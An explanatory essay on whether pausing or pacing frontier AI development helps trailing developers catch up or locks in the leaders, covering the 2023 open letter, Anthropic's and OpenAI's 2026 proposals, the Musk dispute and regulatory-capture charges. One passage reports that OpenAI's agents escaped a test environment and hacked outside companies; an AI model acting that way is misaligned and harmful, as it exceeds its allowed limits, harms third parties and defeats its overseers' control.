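# Whether pausing AI development helps those behind or protects those ahead

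## What a halt would stop, and who is ahead

Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the heads of AI companies have proposed that the developers of the most capable AI models stop or slow their work for a time. They usually argue that the models are improving faster than anyone is learning to test, secure and control them, and that a delay would let this safety work catch up. A halt here means any deliberate stop or slowing of AI development. It can be either a pause, which stops a stated activity entirely for a time, or pacing, which slows progress to a chosen rate.

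Critics suspect proposals of either kind for two opposing reasons. The catch-up charge is that a halt helps the parties that trail by giving them time to close the gap, while the lock-in charge is that it helps the parties in front by freezing or protecting their advantage. A single critic may raise both. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a way to pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that the analyst Holger Mueller then asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market in its own favour or to slow its competitors and win room for its own work. The charges contradict each other less than they seem to, because a firm that leads one rival may trail another, and a rule that stops one stage of the work may leave the next stage untouched.

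### From chips to release

The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. Building one starts with compute, the chips and processing time that a developer uses to train, test and run models. In a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient. Compute is also the easiest ingredient for a government to see and count, because advanced chips come from a handful of manufacturers, fill very large buildings and draw a great deal of power. In a 2023 debate among forecasters and safety activists, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises, participants broadly agreed that states would enforce a ban by monitoring high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not join.

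Research is harder to halt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which contained the June 2026 call, divides the work of making a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research proper (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Most progress comes in small steps, as a team enlarges something, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again. AI now does much of this work, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The Fudan analysts point out that outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. A company could also train a model secretly in a private data centre. A halt can still affect research indirectly, by rationing the compute available for experiments or by imposing a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build its successors.

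The training run is one large computation that sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It is an obvious thing to ban because it has a definite start and size. But under a ban on training, chip makers would keep improving their chips, and researchers would keep looking for more efficient methods, though with fewer large models to test them on. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in the 2023 debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway, so a six-month ban on training might stop very little.

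After training a model, a developer tests it and decides whether to release it. The developer can sell access, publish the model's parameters for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model), or keep the model in-house. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations. A halt at this stage limits misuse by outsiders and costs the developer revenue. But the developer's staff can still use the model to build the next one, so a leader's technical advantage could keep growing out of public view.

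### The parties

Three American companies lead: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Their order depends on the measure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race, citing commercial evidence such as two consecutive profitable quarters. That same month, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the GPT-6 Astra it had just put on sale, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Outsiders learn about such models when the developer decides to tell them, so public rankings may lag behind the true order.

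A follower is already competing but is behind, as Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are among American firms. An entrant has not yet started, and the cost of starting under the new rules matters most to it.

Most arguments about catching up concern Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are behind the leaders but have government backing. They have far less domestic hardware to work with. The Decoder cites an estimate from Anthropic's policy paper that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would reach 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The laboratories nevertheless remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to the use of American compute through data centres in other countries. Axios quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese will not.

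Open-weight developers, which publish the parameters of their models, include several Chinese laboratories and some American firms. Entrants and followers everywhere can get these models at almost no cost, and a later halt would not remove the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Most states have no frontier laboratory and depend on access to models built elsewhere. This dependence became clear on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers and could not restore access for several weeks. For states without a laboratory, a halt agreed among the laboratories' home governments would be another decision made by other countries.

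Suppliers of computing power also have a stake in a halt. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing capacity to laboratories, and Google also has its own laboratory, which a halt would bind. A limit on compute would affect the suppliers directly, whereas a limit on releases would barely change their construction plans.

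### Two ways of being ahead

"Ahead" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The capability gap is how much better the leader's models are at a given moment. The time lead is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level.

The evaluation group METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete reliably, counted in the time a skilled person would take. On this scale, Anthropic reports, Claude went from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to tasks of 12 hours two years later, and the length now doubles roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven. Suppose that a leader's model manages tasks of length A, a follower's manages tasks of length B, and the follower's task length doubles every D months. The time lead is then

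D × log₂(A / B) months.

If a leader is at 16 hours and a follower is at 4, the capability gap is fourfold, or two doublings. A follower that doubles every four months needs eight months to reach 16 hours, while one that doubles every seven months needs fourteen. The same capability gap can therefore mean a different time lead, depending on the follower's speed.

This also complicates the phrase "months behind". People often count the months since the leader passed the follower's current level. That figure equals the time lead only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. The follower may go slower if it has fewer chips, or faster if it can copy known methods.

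In the 2023 debate, some advocates of a halt described a "surgical pause" that would use a lead in AI for safety research. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years to do that research and still get there first. But as Astral Codex Ten notes, nobody may know how long the lead is or when dangerous AI is close.

### The calls, 2023 to 2026

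The first call to draw worldwide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter, whose signatories included Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Other AI work could continue. Because the limit was set at the level of OpenAI's best model, laboratories with weaker models could keep training until they reached it. Fortune (2023) observed that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

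More than 31,000 people signed, but the laboratories continued their work. Few sympathisers supported the exact terms, and the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find a participant to defend a plain six-month pause. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

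On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, one of the leaders, became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Some coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), presented this as a demand to stop at once. Anthropic's conditions were that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, on the same terms and with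 effective verification, since a laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less.

Employees followed on 28 July with the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford said of the signatories he had spoken to, "They don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A little under half of the signatures came from Anthropic. Many others came from OpenAI and Google, a substantial number from Meta, and hardly any from xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

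In September the requests turned towards the present. The lead authors of three state AI safety laws, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing one another. On 12 September, by the dating of Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow the rate at which models improve. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) sets out three steps, each binding a wider circle:

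- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

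None of these steps would stop model training outright. Amodei wrote that the 2023 idea of a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He also argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time while preserving the developers' commercial advantage and the United States' lead. Critics who say a slowdown helps those behind catch up deny that the United States would keep its lead, while those who say it locks in the leaders see protecting the developers' advantage as the motive. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably to Amodei's proposals.

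In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that US law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and that it add speed limits against full recursive self-improvement and a means of pacing the frontier as a whole. He opposes a general pause, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. For the same reason, he would keep export controls on chips while pursuing talks with China. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) notes that he backs three bills on the subject. The law would thus slow American laboratories, while a shortage of compute would slow the Chinese laboratories behind them.

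On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal amounts to a movable ceiling, in that no party may go above it but those below may rise to it. As a measure they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put it forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people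 AI can get*, pointed out that they did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Until someone sets that first limit, nobody can tell whether it would bind only the leaders, their followers as well, or no one for now.

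## The charge that a halt lets trailing parties catch up

A limit set at the level of the best existing model stops the firm that built that model and leaves its rivals free to work. Cases like this give the catch-up charge its force. At its strongest, the charge has four premises:

1. The halt binds the leader more than the follower.
2. The follower keeps moving while the leader waits.
3. The leader cannot regain the lost lead afterwards.
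4. The lead matters, for profit or for security.

If the first two premises hold, the gap narrows. A follower that is eight months behind and keeps its speed through a leader's six-month pause will be two months behind when the pause ends. But a narrower gap matters little if the leader can widen it again or if little depends on it, so a critic who rejects a halt on these grounds also has to defend the last two premises.

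The first premise can hold in several ways. A national law may not reach foreign rivals, and a ceiling applies to everyone but restrains only those who have reached it. Some parties may evade a rule that others obey. Astral Codex Ten points out that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to respect a pause, so weak enforcement would mainly hurt them.

Between firms, the charge is usually about profit, and its weakest premise is the third, because a halted firm keeps its staff, customers and chips. Between states, the charge is about security. The first premise is then automatically true of any halt that a country imposes only on itself, and the third can take an extreme form. If AI systems begin to design their own successors, the first country to reach that point might gain a permanent lead, and a country that lost its lead just before then would never regain it.

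The arguments so far concern the effect of a halt. To make an accusation about motive, a critic only has to show that the person calling for a halt expects to gain from it, and that expectation may be wrong. A halt could also help followers even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. Elon Musk's critics made accusations about both effect and motive at once.

### Musk and the 2023 letter

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. Semafor reported that he had thought OpenAI was fatally behind Google and had offered to run it himself, but that the other founders refused. By 2023 OpenAI was ahead, and Musk started a rival company.

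A Nevada business filing shows that Elon Musk founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March 2023, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. Verdict dates his signature on the Future of Life Institute's letter to 22 March, thirteen days later. The public learned of the company only when the filing surfaced on 14 April. By then he had bought thousands of expensive processors, as Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) noted. He announced xAI on 12 July, the launch date given in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Pastis, 2023). Two days later he described it as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023).

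The accusation came before the public evidence for it. About a week after news of the letter broke, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told CNBC that part of the effort was less well intentioned than the rest, and summarized that part's message as "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up". TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI* carried the interview. Hoffman did not name Musk in that remark, but he did later. Teslarati quotes him as saying that Musk was trying to hire a whole team and set up an AI effort while signing the letter.

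OpenAI then made the charge in court. When Musk sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its founding mission, its lawyers replied that he wanted to exploit other people's work so that xAI could catch up, as Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, OpenAI (2025) extended the argument to the letter in its counterclaims, alleging that the moratorium's effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". It also alleged that Musk had used the months of secrecy to recruit researchers by promising them a rival to OpenAI. OpenAI made these allegations while defending itself against a competitor, but the dates they rest on match the press reports.

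Musk has given three answers. In June 2023, he told a technology conference in France that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). On the day xAI launched, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to develop an AI "in a good way" (NBC San Diego). At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk called the document "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had also signed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, the live coverage that records this exchange, places his signature shortly before xAI's incorporation, but the Nevada filing gives the opposite order.

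xAI already existed when Musk signed the letter, so the letter's failure cannot be why he founded the company. He may have sincerely wanted a pause but expected none and prepared for a race. That would fit what he said in June, and his public warnings about AI long predate xAI. He may instead have signed because he saw an advantage in slowing OpenAI. The dates fit both explanations, and he does not explain in any of his answers why he kept xAI quiet while asking others to stop. The trial did not settle the matter either. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the federal jury sided with OpenAI, but the suit was about OpenAI's founding promises, not Musk's reasons for signing.

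The letter's effect is easier to judge. It set the limit at OpenAI's own best model, so the first two premises hold even with full compliance. Several other signatories besides Musk also had ties to a competitor. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023) lists the founder of Stability AI and engineers from Meta and Google.

OpenAI's phrase "most notably Musk" is harder to defend. In March 2023 xAI was registered but had announced no model. A six-month ceiling starting on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September, only ten weeks after xAI's public launch. Established followers with trained staff and working models could have used that time much better. An entrant with enough money can move quickly. By OpenAI's own account, xAI later built a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips in three months. But a six-month ceiling would have helped a company at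 xAI's stage only a little, and OpenAI would have kept its users and its preparations for the next model.

No laboratory paused, so the outcome cannot show what a pause would have done. Three years later xAI was still behind. Musk testified that it had a "very small market share" and was much smaller than OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*.

Musk was therefore still a follower when he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the endorsement on 12 September, and Bates (2026) quoted him in the headline *'Dario is right'*. Altman, whose company is ahead of Musk's, endorsed the same call. A critic could still read Musk's support as a second attempt to gain time, but if it shows that the plan would narrow OpenAI's lead over xAI, Altman's support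 should show that the plan would preserve that lead. The plan cannot do both by any single measure. One of the two may have misjudged his interest, or each may have had other reasons. The terms also differ from those of 2023, since Amodei did not set a ceiling at one competitor's level.

### The objection that China will win

The version of this charge about states appeared within days of the 2023 letter. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry group whose backers included Google, Cisco and eBay, warned against the United States "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage", ITIF records. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, also declined to support a pause. He told NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", Mollman reports. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,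 called it a collective action problem.

The two objections do not depend on the same premises. Hinton's is that an American pause does not remove the danger if the research happens anyway. It requires only the second premise, that others keep moving, and would hold even for someone who did not care which country led. The Center's objection is about relative position and requires all four premises. A reply to one objection may therefore not answer the other. For instance, if the United States kept its full lead through a short pause, Hinton could still object that dangerous models were on their way.

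By 2026 the objection had reached the US cabinet, with Treasury Secretary Bessent saying "We can't pause." Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers also fear a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China while Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. Axios puts the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%, so many shareholders could lose their savings if a halt ended American firms' lead.

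Many people who want a slowdown share the worry that a halt would let rivals catch up. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, says that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears losing to authoritarian states. The dispute is therefore more about which kinds of halt would endanger a lead over China than about whether that lead matters.

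A halt in one country could even speed up its rivals. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarises, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories based in countries that had not paused, in some cases by working remotely. Belrose expected other governments to invest heavily to leap ahead during the pause, and illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to rent hardware abroad. Belrose also expected foreign progress to limit how long the pause could last, because political pressure to lift it would mount as rivals drew closer, and the government would find it hard to lift it gradually.

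These forecasts are more plausible for a long ban on all large models than for a brief stop. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. A leader can make such a stop and stay ahead if it resumes training before the follower catches up.

### If the follower learns from the leader

Much of the follower's speed may come from the leader, though the second premise treats it as independent. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China. One reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would gain less from distilling them. They would also gain less from stealing American algorithms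 and model parameters, which would be less advanced.

This reply weakens the charge but doesn't defeat it. A follower that copies can still reach the level where the leader stopped, because the leader's released models and published methods remain available. The follower slows only as it nears that level and has to make its own advances. So the capability gap can shrink quite fast at first, then slowly or not at all. How much time this leaves depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

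The group's second argument is about theft. American companies cannot yet protect their models against the intelligence services of a large state. If they race to far more capable systems now, China could have the same capabilities almost at once, leaving the United States with little real lead. Slowing capabilities while hurrying to improve security might give the United States a larger lead at the stage where it matters most. This answers the catch-up charge only if the companies use the time to secure their systems, because a pause without better security would give thieves more time to steal the models.

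AI Futures Project also disputes the third premise. It argues that the United States could speed up again and stay ahead if Chinese dominance became imminent. That would require Washington to notice in time and then act. It might not notice, because a laboratory need not reveal its best models. Belrose expected the decision about when to lift a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research, which could delay a restart as easily as bring it forward. The option to resume is most useful if a government has set out in advance what would trigger it and who would decide.

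### One-sided and joint halts

Axios calls the AI labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each slow down or continue. Each developer's first choice is to continue while the other slows, its second is for both to slow, its third is for both to continue, and its last is to slow alone. Each is better off continuing whatever the other does, so both continue, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

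The catch-up charge describes the fourth outcome, in which one party slows alone, and it is strong against that kind of halt, even allowing for copying. It has little force against the second outcome, a joint halt, because a follower that has also stopped is not catching up. Someone who objects to a joint halt has to argue instead that the other side will cheat, that the terms favour the other side, or that winning the race would be better than stopping it. The last argument changes the ranking of outcomes, because a government confident of reaching powerful AI first, and of controlling it, may prefer the race to any agreement, and then the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

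A follower that cheated on a halt could keep catching up, which would be worse than if it did so openly because the leader would not know. AI Futures Project expects checks between states to require more than checks on domestic companies. Within one country, auditors with wide access and the threat of heavy penalties may be enough, but a state can tamper with equipment in its own data centres or keep some of its chips outside the agreement. The group therefore wants governments to develop verification hardware before they need it.

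Verification can itself help a follower. The same group's plan for an international agreement would make all AI research public, partly because open research is easier to check, but this would also give the leader's methods to everyone behind it. The group therefore finds publication less attractive for the United States acting alone than as part of a deal with China, and notes that the disadvantage depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway. Inspections that confirmed how a company used its chips without exposing its algorithms would avoid much of this problem.

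Even if nobody cheats, whether a pause helps the follower depends on its terms. A joint ceiling above the follower's present level lets the follower rise to it, as the 2023 letter would have done for OpenAI's rivals, while a joint standstill keeps the follower where it is. If a trailing government proposed a shared ceiling at the level of the best American model, officials in Washington could make the same charge that Hoffman made against the letter's signatories. They could test it by offering a standstill with strict inspection. A government that mainly wanted time to catch up would have reason to refuse, but so would one that sincerely feared the danger and was unwilling to stay behind permanently.

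## The charge that a halt protects those in front

A joint halt would stop followers from catching up, so a follower may suspect the leader of wanting one. This suspicion is the lock-in charge. When the leader is a company, critics often speak of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, compared this in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) to the makers of innovative drugs designing the approval process for generics and making it too costly for any generic to reach the market. Capture can happen without bribery, because a regulator that knows less than the industry may sincerely adopt the standards the biggest firm proposes, and those standards will probably suit that firm.

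### How a halt could protect a lead

The simplest version of the charge is that a halt freezes the rankings. When rivals overtake one another every few months, the firm with the best model today cannot count on having it next year. In a halt, the leader gives up further improvements, but its rivals do too, and customers who want the best model still have to buy it from the leader.

The leading firms could profit even from agreeing among themselves to slow down, because each could spend less on its next model without fearing that another would overtake it. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements between rivals, and Amodei, in his plan, asks for government help where the law is an obstacle. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and the White House's AI czar until March 2026, objected to this request. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that the government must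 suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Firms outside a cartel can take its customers, so an agreement among the leading AI developers would protect them for long only if something also held back outsiders. Critics point to compliance costs and limits on open-weight models as barriers that could do this.

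Testing, audits, security and lawyers can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Suppose they cost $50 million a year. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Bloomberg put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion in August 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend two and a half times its revenue. Miller wrote that a ten-person start-up could not staff or even understand the kind of framework that Anthropic can afford. A six-month queue will also do more harm to a firm with a single product and a year's cash than to a firm with several products on sale.

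Open-weight models threaten the leaders' prices, since customers can run them without paying the developer. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that laboratories with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. A law could exclude open-weight models without mentioning them, by requiring every developer to be able to revoke access to its models and repair their safeguards. A developer cannot do either once it has published a model's parameters. Advocates of open models also warn that if the government treats distillation as theft of intellectual property, companies may avoid all open-weight models, including those made without copying another developer's.

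These routes affect different rivals. A freeze most hurts a close follower that was about to overtake the leader, while compliance costs fall most heavily on new entrants. Limits on open weights hurt the developers who publish models and the many firms that build on them. A proposal can protect incumbents by one route but not another, so a general accusation or denial of regulatory capture settles little.

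### Who has made the charge

The charge arose within months of the 2023 open letter. In October of that year Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. At about the same time Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture. Both had opposed the six-month pause that spring. Meta had its own stake in the matter, since it was then publishing the weights of its main models.

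Sacks made this charge while he was White House AI czar, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quoted him with approval and complained that the company was trying to "pull the ladder up" by backing liability rules, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. 404 Media reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, only after legislators exempted all but the biggest laboratories.

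Anthropic went further in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to undergo outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance".

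Miller's article made that accusation six weeks later. Miller treated open-source restrictions, compliance frameworks and export controls as the three main parts of a plan that would entrench Anthropic, and doubted Amodei's motives without claiming to know them. In October, Doescher (2026) wrote in the same publication, in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, that Anthropic could not afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue kept accelerating.

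Some supporters of regulation make the charge too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no rules, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf thinks an unregulated race among a handful of companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and objects to letting the industry police itself. To prevent capture, these critics want someone outside the industry to write the rules, while Sacks wants no approval regime at all.

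The argument over open weights intensified in late July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Sacks said that calling such models tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) recounts that he pointed to two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined.

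Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Amodei agreed with much of Huang's letter but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expected it to help attackers more in the case of biological weapons, because an attacker might be able to make a virus quickly while a defence would take years.

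### The August exchange

In mid-August Gavin Baker, managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management, repeated a rumour about Anthropic on All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes him as saying that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic" and repeated his view that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

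Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything of the kind. "Complete and utter nonsense," wrote Sasha de Marigny, its chief brand and communications officer. Baker thanked an Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, for correcting the record, but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and believed it because it matched Amodei's public messaging. Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly addressed the alleged remark. The evidence is a second-hand report from unnamed people, which the company flatly denies. Even if the report is accurate, the remark was a forecast about AI and is not evidence of how Anthropic would use regulation.

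Amodei's own reply, a long post on X, dealt with regulation instead. Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely without regulation. Fair institutions can spread power, he argued, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he gave examples:

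- SB 53 exempts companies below a size threshold, which he put at $500 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a lower threshold, and Anthropic objected to it.
- The federal testing that Anthropic has advocated would be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them.
- Anthropic's preferred version of "Pacing the Frontier" would adjust the speed of the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up".

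He wrote that the last arrangement would hurt the frontier laboratories' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers. He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models need more compute. Open weights shift only part of that power, and it goes to whoever has the most chips to run them.

Sacks answered that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles, which handles driving licences and car registration in many American states, is known for slow queues. He expected that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind because China would not adopt the same constraints. He said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

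Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily, and large chains probably find compliance easier, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. There are few car makers, but regulation is not the main reason. Kahn added that China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison offers limited reassurance, because a city that loses a few dozen restaurants to red tape still has thousands, while a rule that drives out two of the five or six firms that could challenge the AI leaders changes the market. Amodei's remark about concentration shows that deregulation alone would not spread AI widely, but a badly designed rule can also do the most damage in a market with few competitors.

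### Why Sacks can make both charges

Sacks objected that the same proposal would both protect Anthropic and help China. The two complaints are compatible because they concern different rivals. An American licensing law would burden every American developer, the smaller ones most in proportion to their size, but it would not burden Chinese developers in their home market. Anthropic could then extend its lead over American start-ups while its lead over Moonshot AI shrank.

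Changing the law to answer one of the charges strengthens the other. If Congress exempted everyone except the frontier companies, start-ups would have little to complain of, but the slowdown would fall entirely on the leading American laboratories, and Chinese followers would gain. If Congress instead applied the law to every model sold in the United States, including Chinese ones, American laboratories would be better protected at home, but start-ups that use Kimi would lose the inexpensive model they build on. Pressing both charges as hard as Sacks does rules out most designs for the law, which suits a critic who opposes any such law.

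In September he argued instead that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so if they wanted to slow down, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. In his view, product liability and market pressure already constrain them, so they need neither an antitrust waiver nor an approval process. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group.

Sacks's invitation to slow down voluntarily is hard to reconcile with his argument about China, since a voluntary slowdown would give Chinese laboratories as much time as a compulsory one of the same length. One reason to prefer a voluntary slowdown is that companies can end it overnight, while an agency may outlast the reason for creating it. The companies can reply that competitive pressure keeps any of them from slowing alone, and that antitrust law may forbid them to slow together. If so, Sacks was inviting them to slow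 down while opposing the legal change that would let them do so.

### Locking in a national lead

Between countries, the wish to lock in a lead is explicit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, describes two futures for the competition between the United States and China. It puts American models at least several months ahead and says that action now could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". In the favourable scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, it would be only a few months behind, and quicker to use AI in its economy and army.

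The measures are to stop chip smuggling, close China's access to American chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It predicts that the advantage will compound, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find more efficient methods.

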